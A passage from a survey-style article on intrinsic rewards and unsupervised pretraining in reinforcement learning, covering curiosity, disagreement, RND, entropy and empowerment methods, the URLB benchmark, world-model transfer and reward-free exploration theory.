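where $f_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ for observation $x_t$ and action $a_t$, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. In unfamiliar situations the networks make different guesses. With enough experience of the random pixel they all predict about 0.5, so the variance disappears even though every prediction is still wrong.

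The difference is easy to calculate if each model predicts the average of the $n$ pixel values in its own sample. The table also includes the drop in error from one more observation, which corresponds to Schmidhuber's reward for improvement.

| Observations per model | Expected squared error | Drop in error from one more observation | Expected disagreement of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.0023 | 0.02 |
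| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.000025 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.250025 | 0.0000000025 | 0.00002 |

Pathak and colleagues found the same pattern in a test on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After long training, prediction error still gave a higher reward for the 1s, but disagreement gave almost no reward for either.

They also trained a real robot arm to explore a table of objects. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions touched objects it had never seen, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. The disagreement reward alone does not explain all of this gap, because the two policies were also trained differently. The formula for disagreement does not involve the actual next state, so the researchers could adjust the policy by differentiating the reward directly,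 while the comparison policy learned by trial and error. An ensemble also takes more computation to run. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the disagreement method used 26.47 million parameters for its forward models, against 2.65 million for the single model in ICM.

### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues avoided the forward model altogether. Their method, random network distillation or RND, starts with a target network that has random weights and never trains. The target turns each observation $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, and a second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same vector. The reward is the predictor's error:

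$$r = \bigl\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\bigr\|^2$$

The target's output is useful only because the predictor learns to match it on familiar observations and usually fails to match it on new ones. A powerful enough predictor could in principle match the target everywhere, which would remove the reward for new states too. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on many images of the digit 0 and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on unseen images of the second digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit grew, so the error did track novelty.

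"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or capacity, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only the lack of examples indicates that the input is new. RND removes randomness and lack of capacity as causes, because the target network always gives the same output for the same input and the predictor can be large enough to represent it.

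Suppose the agent flips a coin. A forward model predicts the result in advance and is wrong half the time. RND compares its networks only after the coin has landed, and once the predictor has been trained on enough heads and tails, neither result brings much reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent with a forward-model bonus kept moving between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the model could not reliably predict whether one more step would take the agent through the door. Agents trained on the RND reward alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21.

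RND's protection against noise is incomplete. A coin has two faces, but a 42-by-42 screen of random black and white pixels can show about $10^{531}$ pictures, so the same one will practically never appear twice. The reward fades only if what the predictor learns from some noise patterns carries over to others. That may be why Laskin and colleagues warn that noisy screens can also be a problem for RND.

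Because the target is random, two equally unfamiliar states can also start with different rewards. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reduces this inconsistency by having the predictor learn the average of several random targets, so that an extreme output from one target has less effect. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses it by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

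### Distance from past states

Data-based rewards aim for even coverage, whether or not the agent can already predict what it will see. The usual measure of coverage is the entropy of the state occupancy, which is the share of time $d(s)$ that a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$H = -\sum_s d(s)\,\log d(s)$$

An agent that divides its time equally among four places has an entropy of 2 bits. If it spends 97% of its time in one place and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.

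For camera images, which rarely repeat, Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, estimate entropy from distances between encoded images. If a sphere around a point has to reach a long way to include its $k$ nearest neighbours, the agent has seldom visited that region. The density there is roughly $k$ divided by the number of points times the sphere's volume. Entropy is the average of minus the log density, so up to a constant it is the average log volume of these spheres. Each state's contribution to that average can serve as its reward. Their method, Active Pre-Training or APT, uses a slightly smoothed version:

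$$r = \log\Bigl(1 + \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|z - z_j\|^{m}\Bigr)$$

where $z$ is the encoded state, the $z_j$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours and $m$ is the number of dimensions in the encoding. Take a one-dimensional case with three neighbours and natural logarithms. A state at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 from its neighbours earns 0.13, while one at distances of 4, 5 and 6 earns 1.79. To compute the reward in training, the program draws a random batch from the agent's past experience, encodes it and finds each state's neighbours within the batch.

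The reward depends on which images the encoder places close together. Liu and Abbeel train the encoder contrastively, making two copies of each image with small shifts and colour changes, and teaching it to place the copies near each other and away from other images. The encoder therefore learns to ignore small shifts, but probably not the noise on a noisy screen, because a unique noise pattern helps distinguish one image from the rest. If it encodes the noise, each new view of the screen will be far from all earlier ones.

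The encoder and the explorer also depend on each other, as Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations*, explain. A good encoder needs varied images, but the agent needs a good encoder to find them. Their method, ProtoRL, trains both together and summarises past experience in 512 reference points called prototypes:

1. The encoder turns an observation into a vector, and the program expresses the vector as a set of probabilities over the prototypes.
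2. A slowly updated copy of the encoder does the same for the next observation, under a rule that spreads each batch evenly over all the prototypes.
3. The encoder and prototypes train to predict the second set of probabilities from the first observation.
4. The program uses the prototypes to draw an evenly spread sample of past states, and rewards the agent for its distance from the nearest ones.

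Laskin and colleagues write the two rewards in the same simplified form:

$$r_t \propto \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \|z_t - z_j\|$$

APT draws the neighbours $z_j$ from a random batch, while ProtoRL draws them from the prototypes. A random batch may contain no open drawers, which makes an open drawer look new again. An evenly spread sample makes this less likely. ProtoRL also blocks the exploration reward's gradients from reaching the encoder, so the agent cannot increase its reward by distorting the distances.

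### Control and distinguishable skills

A random screen is far from past states and impossible to predict, but the agent has no control over what it shows. Empowerment, which *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces to Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, measures this kind of control:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the next state $S'$ reveals about the action $A$. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that this distribution is used only to measure the state and is not the policy the agent follows.

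In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent in the middle of a grid can move to four squares, so its empowerment for one step is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, which gives three outcomes and 1.58 bits. If every action has the same result, empowerment is zero. The agent also has zero empowerment over a pixel that is random whatever the agent does. An agent that maximises empowerment over several steps moves towards places from which it can reach many others.

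The standard way to compute the maximum, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, is slow. It starts with some distribution over actions, estimates how much the outcome reveals about each action, adjusts the probabilities and repeats. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), this took too much computation for a robot to do while operating, so that paper and others developed approximations. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) later applied the measure to a human next to a robot, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the human's environment.

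*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) applies a related idea to whole patterns of behaviour. Its method, DIAYN, gives the policy an extra input $z$, the number of a skill, and rewards the agent when an observer could tell from the state which skill is active. *ELSIM* (2020) breaks the training into four steps:

1. The program draws a skill at random, with equal probability for each.
2. The agent acts with that skill number as an input to its policy.
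3. A network called the discriminator learns to guess the skill from the states that the agent reaches.
4. The policy learns from a reward based on the discriminator's guess.

$$r_t = \log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z)$$

Here $q(z \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. Suppose there are 16 equally likely skills, the number in Laskin and colleagues' benchmark. If the discriminator gives each skill a probability of 1/16, the reward is zero. If it gives the correct skill a probability of one half, the reward is 3 bits, and if it gives it a probability of one, the reward is 4 bits. If it confidently picks the wrong skill, the reward is negative. The full objective also rewards randomness in the actions, so a skill has to stay recognisable when the agent varies its movements.

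The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two terms encourage the agent to visit many states overall but few within any one skill. Visiting few states suits a skill such as holding the middle drawer open, but not one such as inspecting every drawer.

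Skills can also be easy to tell apart without being useful. If two skills hold the gripper still in places 1 cm apart, a perfect discriminator gives 1 bit, the same as if each skill explored half of the room. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes this objection to mutual information, which can rank two sets of skills equally even though one explores better.

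The discriminator's reward also discourages exploration. When a skill reaches an unfamiliar state, the discriminator may identify the skill no better than chance, so the reward is near zero, whereas a familiar state could have given 4 bits. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) counters this by adding a reward for disagreement among several discriminators, much as Pathak and colleagues use disagreement among forward models. The disagreement is high in new states and fades as the discriminators learn.

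### Playing games without the score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) tested how well agents learn when prediction error is their only reward. The researchers trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two physics simulations and two versions of a 3D maze. In the main experiments, they used scores only to judge the results, not to reward the agents. They also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because this signal can give away the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step spent alive is enough to teach an agent to score well.

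Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. With ICM's inverse-model features, curious agents collected more game reward than random agents in 75% of the Atari games, and with features from a fixed random network they did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Mario, a curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

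Breakout shows why an agent driven by curiosity can also score well. Each hit removes bricks and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent that looks for surprises therefore keeps the ball in play and earns points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers create this overlap by arranging levels so that players keep seeing new things as they progress. In other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

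If the explanation is right, the results are weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed to reward progress with novelty, such as a kitchen cabinet, where the most surprising thing a robot can do is seldom the most useful. The games also contained little of the randomness that traps a curious agent, so the researchers tested its effect by adding a television to one version of the maze, along with an action that changed the channel. They gave agents both the curiosity reward and a reward for reaching a distant room. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the room consistently. In a later test on the same kind of maze, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta found that disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the television and better with it.

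### Unsafe exploration

The curious agents in these games usually avoided dying, but only because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. If death had led to an unfamiliar scene, the same reward would have encouraged dying. Danger itself did little to deter the RND agents. Once they had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were difficult to reach.

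A skull in a video game can't hurt anyone, but the same reward could make a robot break things. It could earn reward for knocking a glass off a cabinet because the fall is hard to predict, the shards look unlike anything in its records, or a discriminator can easily recognise a skill that breaks glasses. Empowerment offers the robot some protection, because a damaged arm can reach fewer states, but it gives weight to the glass or a person nearby only as things the robot can affect.

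Laskin and colleagues warn that agents trained without a task reward, including by the methods in their own benchmark, may develop policies that conflict with human intent, and that more capable robots could harm themselves or their surroundings. They recommend research on keeping exploration within a broad set of human preferences, such as not damaging the environment.

Such limits can come from recorded human or animal movement. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) uses data to guide DIAYN's search for skills. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) adds a second discriminator that learns to distinguish the agent's movements from recorded ones, so the agent has to find skills that differ from one another but still resemble the recordings. Written instructions can also narrow exploration, as in Adeniji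 and colleagues' pretraining.

These methods make harmful behaviour less likely if the recordings and instructions contain none, but they do not rule it out. Adeniji and colleagues, who were not aiming at safety, gave novelty nine times the weight of the language score. If both terms ranged from 0 to 1, a movement that raised novelty by 0.12 would make up for losing the whole language score. A reliable safeguard needs a limit that no amount of novelty can outweigh, such as a cap on the gripper's force.

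## Does pretraining on a self-supervised reward speed up later tasks?

Pretraining on a self-supervised reward can speed up later tasks. In some simulated walking and reaching tasks, agents that had first explored without a task reward came close to the usual score with a twentieth of the usual practice on each task. These agents carried over a world model from the exploration phase. Earlier agents, which carried over a policy and a critic instead, gained much less, and some did no better than agents without pretraining.

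### A benchmark with two phases

Laskin and colleagues built URLB to compare self-supervised rewards under equal conditions. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane has to stand, walk, run and flip. A four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a Jaco robot arm has to reach four targets. An agent first trains in one of the bodies for up to 2 million steps with only a self-supervised reward. Starting from its pretrained networks, it then trains on one task for 100,000 steps with that task's reward.

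The researchers divided each score by that of a reference agent trained on the task reward alone for 2 million steps. They would consider the benchmark solved if pretrained agents matched the reference agent's score within their 100,000 steps. The researchers tested eight methods, including ICM, disagreement, RND, APT, ProtoRL and DIAYN, with ten random seeds per task. Some agents received the exact state of the body, and others received only camera images.

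No method solved it, and the best reached 40 to 70% of the reference. For agents that received states, starting from random networks was competitive with most of the methods. The benefit varied greatly between bodies, as these average scores after 100,000 steps on the task show.

| Task, learned from states | No pretraining | ICM | Disagreement | RND | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 748 | 713 | 782 | 828 | 759 |
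| Four-legged walking | 229 | 143 | 721 | 826 | 434 |
| Arm, top left target | 116 | 119 | 117 | 111 | 112 |

On the four-legged robot, RND more than tripled the score. ICM seems to have lowered it, though scores varied enough between seeds that the drop could be due to chance. On the arm, none of the four methods made a noticeable difference.

Most methods scored 20 to 50% lower when agents had to learn from images, but the scores of agents without pretraining fell too. In two-legged walking from images, an agent without pretraining scored 141 and one pretrained on disagreement scored 424. The researchers concluded that much of the benefit came from learning to interpret images before the task began, but pretraining on disagreement did not improve scores on any of the four-legged tasks from images.

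More pretraining often failed to help. Laskin and colleagues grouped the methods into three families and tested each family on three bodies, with states and with images, for a total of 18 comparisons. In nine of them, longer pretraining left the score on later tasks unchanged or lowered it. For example, APS, which adds a skill reward to APT's, averaged 165 on the arm with states after 100,000 steps of pretraining, but 84 after 2 million. Without pretraining, the average was 100.

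Methods that reward recognisable skills did worst overall. Laskin and colleagues suspect that these methods learned too few skills. In URLB, an episode continues after the body falls over, so the skills that are easiest to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. Many earlier tests ended the episode at a fall, which gave the agent a hint about the task and hid this weakness.

### Pretraining a world model

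In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) attributed the weak results to training the networks in URLB's agents to maximize a self-supervised reward that disappears when the task begins. They therefore used Dreamer, an agent with a world model that predicts compressed camera images. When a task arrives, the agent learns to predict the task's reward from the compressed images, and its policy can then train on imagined sequences as well as real ones.

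They also added a planner, Dyna-MPC. Before each action, it samples hundreds of short action sequences, some of them from the policy, and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate of the rewards that would follow, then shifts its sampling towards the best sequences and repeats.

The researchers compared the following agents, which all learned from images and had 100,000 steps on each task. "Selective transfer" means the researchers chose which networks to keep when the reward changed.

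| Agent | Pretraining | World model | Selective transfer | Planner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | no | no | no | no | 17.66% |
| DreamerV2 | no | yes | no | no | 28.16% |
| Disagreement | yes | no | no | no | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | yes | yes | no | no | 76.59% |
| Plan2Explore | yes | yes | yes | no | 83.07% |
| Plan2Explore | yes | yes | yes | yes | 88.86% |
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | 93.59% |

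Plan2Explore uses disagreement as its reward inside a world-model agent. The full method instead rewards the agent for how much each new image changes the model's estimate of the current state.

Compared with DrQ-v2, the world model alone added about 11 percentage points and pretraining alone about 21. Together they added 59, far more than the sum. A world model that starts untrained has only 100,000 steps to learn how the body moves, while a pretrained one has already learned much of this.

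The 93.59% is relative to a Dreamer agent trained for 2 million steps on each task. Using URLB's reference instead makes little difference, giving an average of about 95%. The method reached 121% on the two-legged flip but only 71% on four-legged running, and capping each task at 100% would lower the average to about 90%. Scores kept rising when the researchers extended pretraining beyond 2 million steps, especially up to 4 million.

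### What survives a change of reward

Rajeswar and colleagues pretrained networks with several self-supervised rewards and tested which ones were worth keeping for later tasks. Keeping the world model improved results the most, while keeping the critic consistently made them worse. Keeping the policy helped slightly on the two-legged tasks and a lot on the four-legged ones, but made results worse on the arm tasks. They therefore always kept the world model and discarded the critic, but kept the policy only where the task reward was dense.

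A world model predicts what happens after an action, which doesn't depend on the reward. Pulling a handle moves a drawer whether the robot is rewarded for novelty or for opening that drawer. The critic estimates future reward, so its estimates no longer apply when the reward changes. After novelty pretraining, it might give a high value to a corner the gripper has seldom visited and a low value to the familiar middle drawer. Starting the new task with those estimates would train the policy toward the wrong behavior until the critic had unlearned them.

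Whether keeping a pretrained policy helps depends on the task. The walking tasks reward movement at most steps, so an agent that can already move its legs gets some reward immediately and can improve from there. The arm task gives a reward only when the arm is near its target. Exploration had taught the arm to move far from its starting position, but the targets were usually closer, so a random policy was more likely to find them. When the researchers shrank the rewarded area, the pretrained policy's disadvantage grew.

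Even the world model needed further training. Across the twelve tasks, the more fine-tuning changed the model's predictions, the further planning with the original model tended to fall behind planning with the updated one (correlation −0.62). URLB also makes transfer easy because the agent's body and surroundings stay the same between pretraining and fine-tuning. In a separate test, the researchers added delays, noise and altered leg lengths during fine-tuning. On the two milder versions of four-legged walking, their agent still did better after 100,000 steps than Dreamer without pretraining did after a million.

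Keller and colleagues used a similar division when they compared self-supervised rewards. For each new task, they kept the world model and the recorded experience but started with a new policy, critic and reward predictor. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, they found that training the new policy for longer inside the fixed world model could improve its first attempts but make it learn worse from real experience later. Apparently, a policy can overfit to a world model that is still incomplete.

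### Reusing the recorded experience

The recorded experience survives a change of reward better than any network, because a record of what happened contains no estimate of how good it was. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a method called ExORL on this fact:

1. An agent explores with a self-supervised reward, and the program stores every state, action and next state.
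2. Once someone has chosen a task, the program computes the task reward for each stored step.
3. A new policy trains on these relabelled records without acting in the environment again.

Training on fixed records is usually difficult because an algorithm can overestimate actions missing from the records and can't try them. Researchers have designed special algorithms to avoid this problem, but Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms could match or outperform the special ones when trained on exploratory data, presumably because varied records leave fewer actions untested.

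Relabelling works only if the program can compute the task reward from the records. If a simulator logged the position of every drawer, the program can apply the 54 mm check to old data, but if a robot stored only camera images, the program needs a success classifier first. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, point out that in many tasks with sparse rewards, the agent observes success only by reaching the goal. They therefore focus on transferring the policy.

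The ROVER paper tested ExORL's procedure on a small scale in grid worlds, with mixed results. In a row of five rooms with the goal in the last one, the specialized offline algorithm CQL was trained on data from six exploration policies. It reached the goal only with ROVER's data, taking 26 steps. The ordinary algorithm DDPG did best on data from CIC, a skill-based method, averaging 143 steps when each failure counted as 300. ROVER's data contained many complete routes from the start, which suited CQL, while CIC's data covered the rooms more evenly, which suited DDPG. The best data for one algorithm may therefore not be the best for another.

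### Recent methods in small worlds

A policy trained on novelty moves on once a place has become familiar, so its pretraining records may cover every room even though the final policy spends nearly all its time in one. ROVER addresses this by minimising the probability that two independent draws from the state occupancy give the same state. This probability is 0.25 for a policy that divides its time equally among four places, and 0.94 for one that spends 97% of its time in one place and 1% in each of the other three.

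Pratticò and colleagues tested ROVER mainly in grid worlds of about 100 states with four possible moves. In a two-room world, DDPG learned to reach a goal faster when it started from ROVER's policy than when it started from scratch or from the policies of four other methods. In a U-shaped maze, ROVER's final policy covered 81% of the maze when learned from images and 83% when learned from states, while RND's covered 24% and 48%. But a random policy covered 76%, more than any pretrained policy except ROVER's two and the one CIC learned from states, so an agent hardly needs pretraining to explore a maze that small.

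*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) used a larger range of tasks. Its method, ULEE, trains an agent on goals the system sets for itself and gives the agent many consecutive episodes on each goal. The policy receives its earlier observations, actions and rewards as input, so it can learn from past attempts without changing its weights. A second policy searches for difficult goals, and a third network predicts how often the agent will succeed after some practice. Training concentrates on goals with a predicted success rate between 10% and 90%, because the agent learns little from goals it always or never reaches.

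The test worlds were 13-by-13 grids divided into four or six rooms, and the agent saw only a 5-by-5 area. Tasks involved moving and combining objects under rules the agent had to discover. Within 20 episodes, ULEE's policy reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals as a random policy or one pretrained with DIAYN. It was also a better starting point for up to a billion steps of fine-tuning on 2,048 tasks, whereas DIAYN's small early advantage soon disappeared. ULEE's policy still could not solve the hardest tasks. In two of the three sets of worlds, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks before fine-tuning.

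ULEE also relied on a person to choose what counted as a goal. In the main version, a goal was a count of each kind of object on the grid, and in another it was the exact arrangement of the grid. On a door-unlocking test, the main version scored 0.75 and the other scored 0.02, about the same as random play. Choosing what counts as a goal therefore involves guessing something about the later tasks.

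The evidence for empowerment comes from a simple grid world. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) rewarded an agent for moving to squares from which it could reach many others. The result depends on how many steps ahead empowerment is measured. At 32 steps, the agent could reach most of the grid from anywhere, so nearly all squares earned the same reward. To avoid choosing one distance, they added up empowerment over many, giving less weight to longer ones.

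Schneider and colleagues then fine-tuned the agents to reach particular squares. Pretraining clearly helped REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, and helped a basic actor-critic method somewhat less. It helped DQN modestly and didn't clearly improve PPO, a more advanced algorithm. They suggest that pretraining steadies learning, which the advanced algorithms already do by other means. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the simpler algorithms received the agent's position as input and learned one goal at a time, while PPO and DQN received images and had a goal that kept changing.

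### How many tasks repay the cost?

URLB's scores leave out the cost of pretraining, because Laskin and colleagues assume that agents have unlimited access to steps without a task reward. Suppose instead that every step costs the same. For one body with four tasks, pretraining and fine-tuning take 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 million steps, while training separately on each task takes 4 × 2 = 8 million. For $N$ tasks, the two costs are equal when

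$$2 + 0.1N = 2N, \qquad N = \frac{2}{1.9} \approx 1.05$$

A single task is slightly cheaper without pretraining, at 2 million steps against 2.1 million. From the second task on, pretraining is cheaper.

This calculation assumes that fine-tuning reaches the reference score. Rajeswar and colleagues came close on average, but most of the original URLB agents did not, so for them the comparison doesn't hold. It also assumes that an agent without pretraining needs all 2 million steps to do as well. More generally, let $P$ be the number of pretraining steps, $F$ the fine-tuning steps per task, $S$ the steps that an agent without pretraining needs for the same score, and $c$ the cost of a reward-free step relative to a step with the task reward. The break-even point is then

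$$N = \frac{cP}{S - F}$$

If an agent without pretraining could reach the same score in 500,000 steps, the number of tasks needed to offset the pretraining steps would rise to five. If it could do so in 100,000, as it nearly could in two-legged walking from states, pretraining would not save steps overall, however many tasks followed.

The cost of a reward-free step matters just as much. When a person has to judge success, steps with a task reward are expensive, and pretraining recovers its cost on the first task if a reward-free step costs less than 95% as much as a step with a task reward. On a real robot, reward-free steps may cost more, because free exploration wears out joints and breaks things. If they cost five times as much as steps with a task reward, pretraining would take six tasks to recover its cost. The formula also leaves out computing time, which a world model and a planner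 increase.

Pratticò and colleagues divide the number of pretraining steps by the number of possible goals. ROVER needed about 2,800 steps to cover a world of 43 states and 10,800 to cover one of 153, or roughly 70 steps per state in both cases. That is the number of pretraining steps per task only if someone eventually uses every state as a goal. For a single goal in the larger world, pretraining takes the full 10,800 steps.

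ULEE's pretraining took 6.25 billion steps, including the search for goals. That is about 3 million steps for each of the 2,048 fine-tuning tasks, six times the largest fine-tuning budget. Agents trained from scratch did not get these extra steps, so the comparison shows that ULEE speeds up learning once the tasks are known, but not that it reduces the total number of training steps. The extra steps may hardly matter in a fast simulator, since Pappalardo ran every experiment on a single graphics card, but a robot taking ten steps per second would need almost 20 years to collect the same experience.

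## What can be proved about preparing for an unknown reward?

An agent can prepare for every possible reward at once, but this provably takes about $S$ times as many episodes as preparing for one known reward, where $S$ is the number of states. Some skill-learning methods provably give the best starting point for the least favourable reward, although the skills they learn leave out many tasks. These theorems apply to small, idealised worlds, and recent work on fine-tuning shows how an agent can lose the benefit of a good starting point.

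### Exploring before anyone names a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The agent first acts for a number of episodes without reward and records what each action led to. Someone then names a reward function, and the agent has to compute a good policy from its records alone. That person may name any number of reward functions, and may study the records for weak spots first.

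The world has $S$ states and $A$ actions, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step pays between 0 and 1. A policy is good enough if its expected total is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Jin and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the program sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and a standard algorithm learns policies that get there.
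2. The agent runs policies picked at random from this collection and records the results.
3. The program counts how often each action led to each next state, which gives estimated probabilities.
4. For each reward that someone names, the program plans a policy using these estimates.

There are some states that no policy can reach more than, say, once in a million episodes. The proof excludes these states because they add almost nothing to any policy's return.

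The method needs about $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Jin and colleagues proved that every method needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, later closed the gap in the power of $H$. An agent given one reward from the start needs about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which is smaller than that minimum by a factor of $S$. If the effects of actions can change from step to step, the minimum is about $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$, which a method from 2021 achieves. One known reward requires $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ in that setting, so the extra factor is still $S$.

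Spreading visits by maximising entropy is a less reliable way to prepare. An agent that divides its time equally among 100 states has an entropy of 4.605 (in natural logarithms), and one that divides its time equally among only 99 of them still has 4.595. If the reward were for the state it never visited, the second agent would have no useful records. Jin and colleagues calculated that the number of episodes an earlier entropy-maximising algorithm needs grows with $S^5$. Ridel and Cohen instead start from the sum of the logarithms of each state's share of visits, which falls without limit as any share approaches zero.

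### What the extra factor buys

The extra episodes make the agent's estimates accurate for every destination at once. Suppose an action drops a ball into one of 100 bins with equal probability, and the agent estimates the probabilities from 10,000 drops. If someone names 50 bins beforehand, the estimated chance of the ball landing in one of them is typically off by about 0.004. If someone instead waits for the results and names the bins that came up more often than expected, the estimate is too high by about 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.004 takes a million drops, 100 times as many.

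When the reward is known, an agent only has to estimate the average payoff of each action, and the number of tries this takes doesn't depend on how many states the action can lead to. To prepare for arbitrary rewards, the agent needs about $S$ times as many tries for each of the $S \times A$ pairs of state and action. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses an environment with many actions that lead to nearly uniformly random next states.

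*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares this data requirement with that of learning $k$ tasks separately. If we ignore differences in the power of $H$, reward-free exploration starts to need less data at about $k = S$, which would be about 153 tasks in the 153-state grid that Pratticò and colleagues used. But separate training wastes data, because the agent relearns the same environment for every task.

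### If the list of tasks is short

Jin and colleagues left open whether preparing for a few rewards, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, would take less exploration. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that it does. For a moderate number of such rewards and a small enough $\epsilon$, the extra factor of $S$ disappears. The agent doesn't have to see the rewards while it explores, as long as nobody picks them based on its records. In the bin example, this means naming the 50 bins beforehand.

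*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies an agent that knows all $M$ rewards from the start. The method uses one set of records for all the tasks and explores more for the rewards whose estimates are least certain. The last column below gives the data needed relative to one known reward in a world of 100 states, again ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

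| The agent prepares for | Episodes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 1 |
| 1,000 known rewards, separately | $1000 \cdot SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 1,000 |
| 1,000 known rewards, together | $SAH^3\log(1000)/\epsilon^2$ | about 7 |
| Any reward | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 100 |

Chen and Zhang's lower bound grows with $\log M$ until $\log M$ reaches $S$. Preparing to reach any one of the 100 states means preparing for 100 rewards, and $\log 100$ is only 4.6. But there are $2^{100}$ ways to mark each state as good or bad, and the logarithm of that number is 69, not far from the maximum of 100. Preparing for every possible reward therefore raises the bound mostly because it includes arbitrary combinations of states, few of which anyone would want as a task.

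The saving is smaller in practice if the rewards stay hidden. Ridel and Cohen's method has an additional term of $S^2AH^4/\epsilon$. With 100 states, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this term reduces the saving from a factor of 100 to about 5. Chen and Zhang's method has no such term, but its agent can use the rewards while exploring.

### Policies as points in a polytope

An agent can keep a set of skills, or one policy to fine-tune, instead of making a new plan from recorded experience. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses geometry to study how well each option prepares the agent for an unknown reward.

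A policy's state occupancy lists the share of time it spends in each of the $S$ states. These shares add up to 1. With three states, each possible occupancy is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for spending all the time in one state. The environment usually allows only part of this triangle. An agent can achieve any point on the line segment between two achievable points by choosing at random between their policies at the start of each episode, with suitable odds. A single policy with the same occupancy also exists. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents.

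A reward that depends only on the state is a list of $S$ numbers, which one can draw as an arrow. Up to a constant factor, a policy's expected return is

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$. Maximising the return means going as far as possible in the arrow's direction without leaving the polytope. That always leads to a corner, or to an edge or face whose corners are equally good. Conversely, every corner is the best choice for some reward.

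### The best start against the worst reward

DIAYN and similar methods look for skills with high mutual information between the skill and the states it visits. This equals the average distance of the skills' occupancies from their overall average $\rho$, if one measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\rho' \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_s \rho'(s)\,\log\frac{\rho'(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

Maximising the mutual information between skills and states pushes the skills to corners of the polytope of achievable occupancies. By a known result in information theory, it also minimises the distance from the skills' average occupancy to the farthest achievable one, much as a town might place a fire station to shorten the longest journey.

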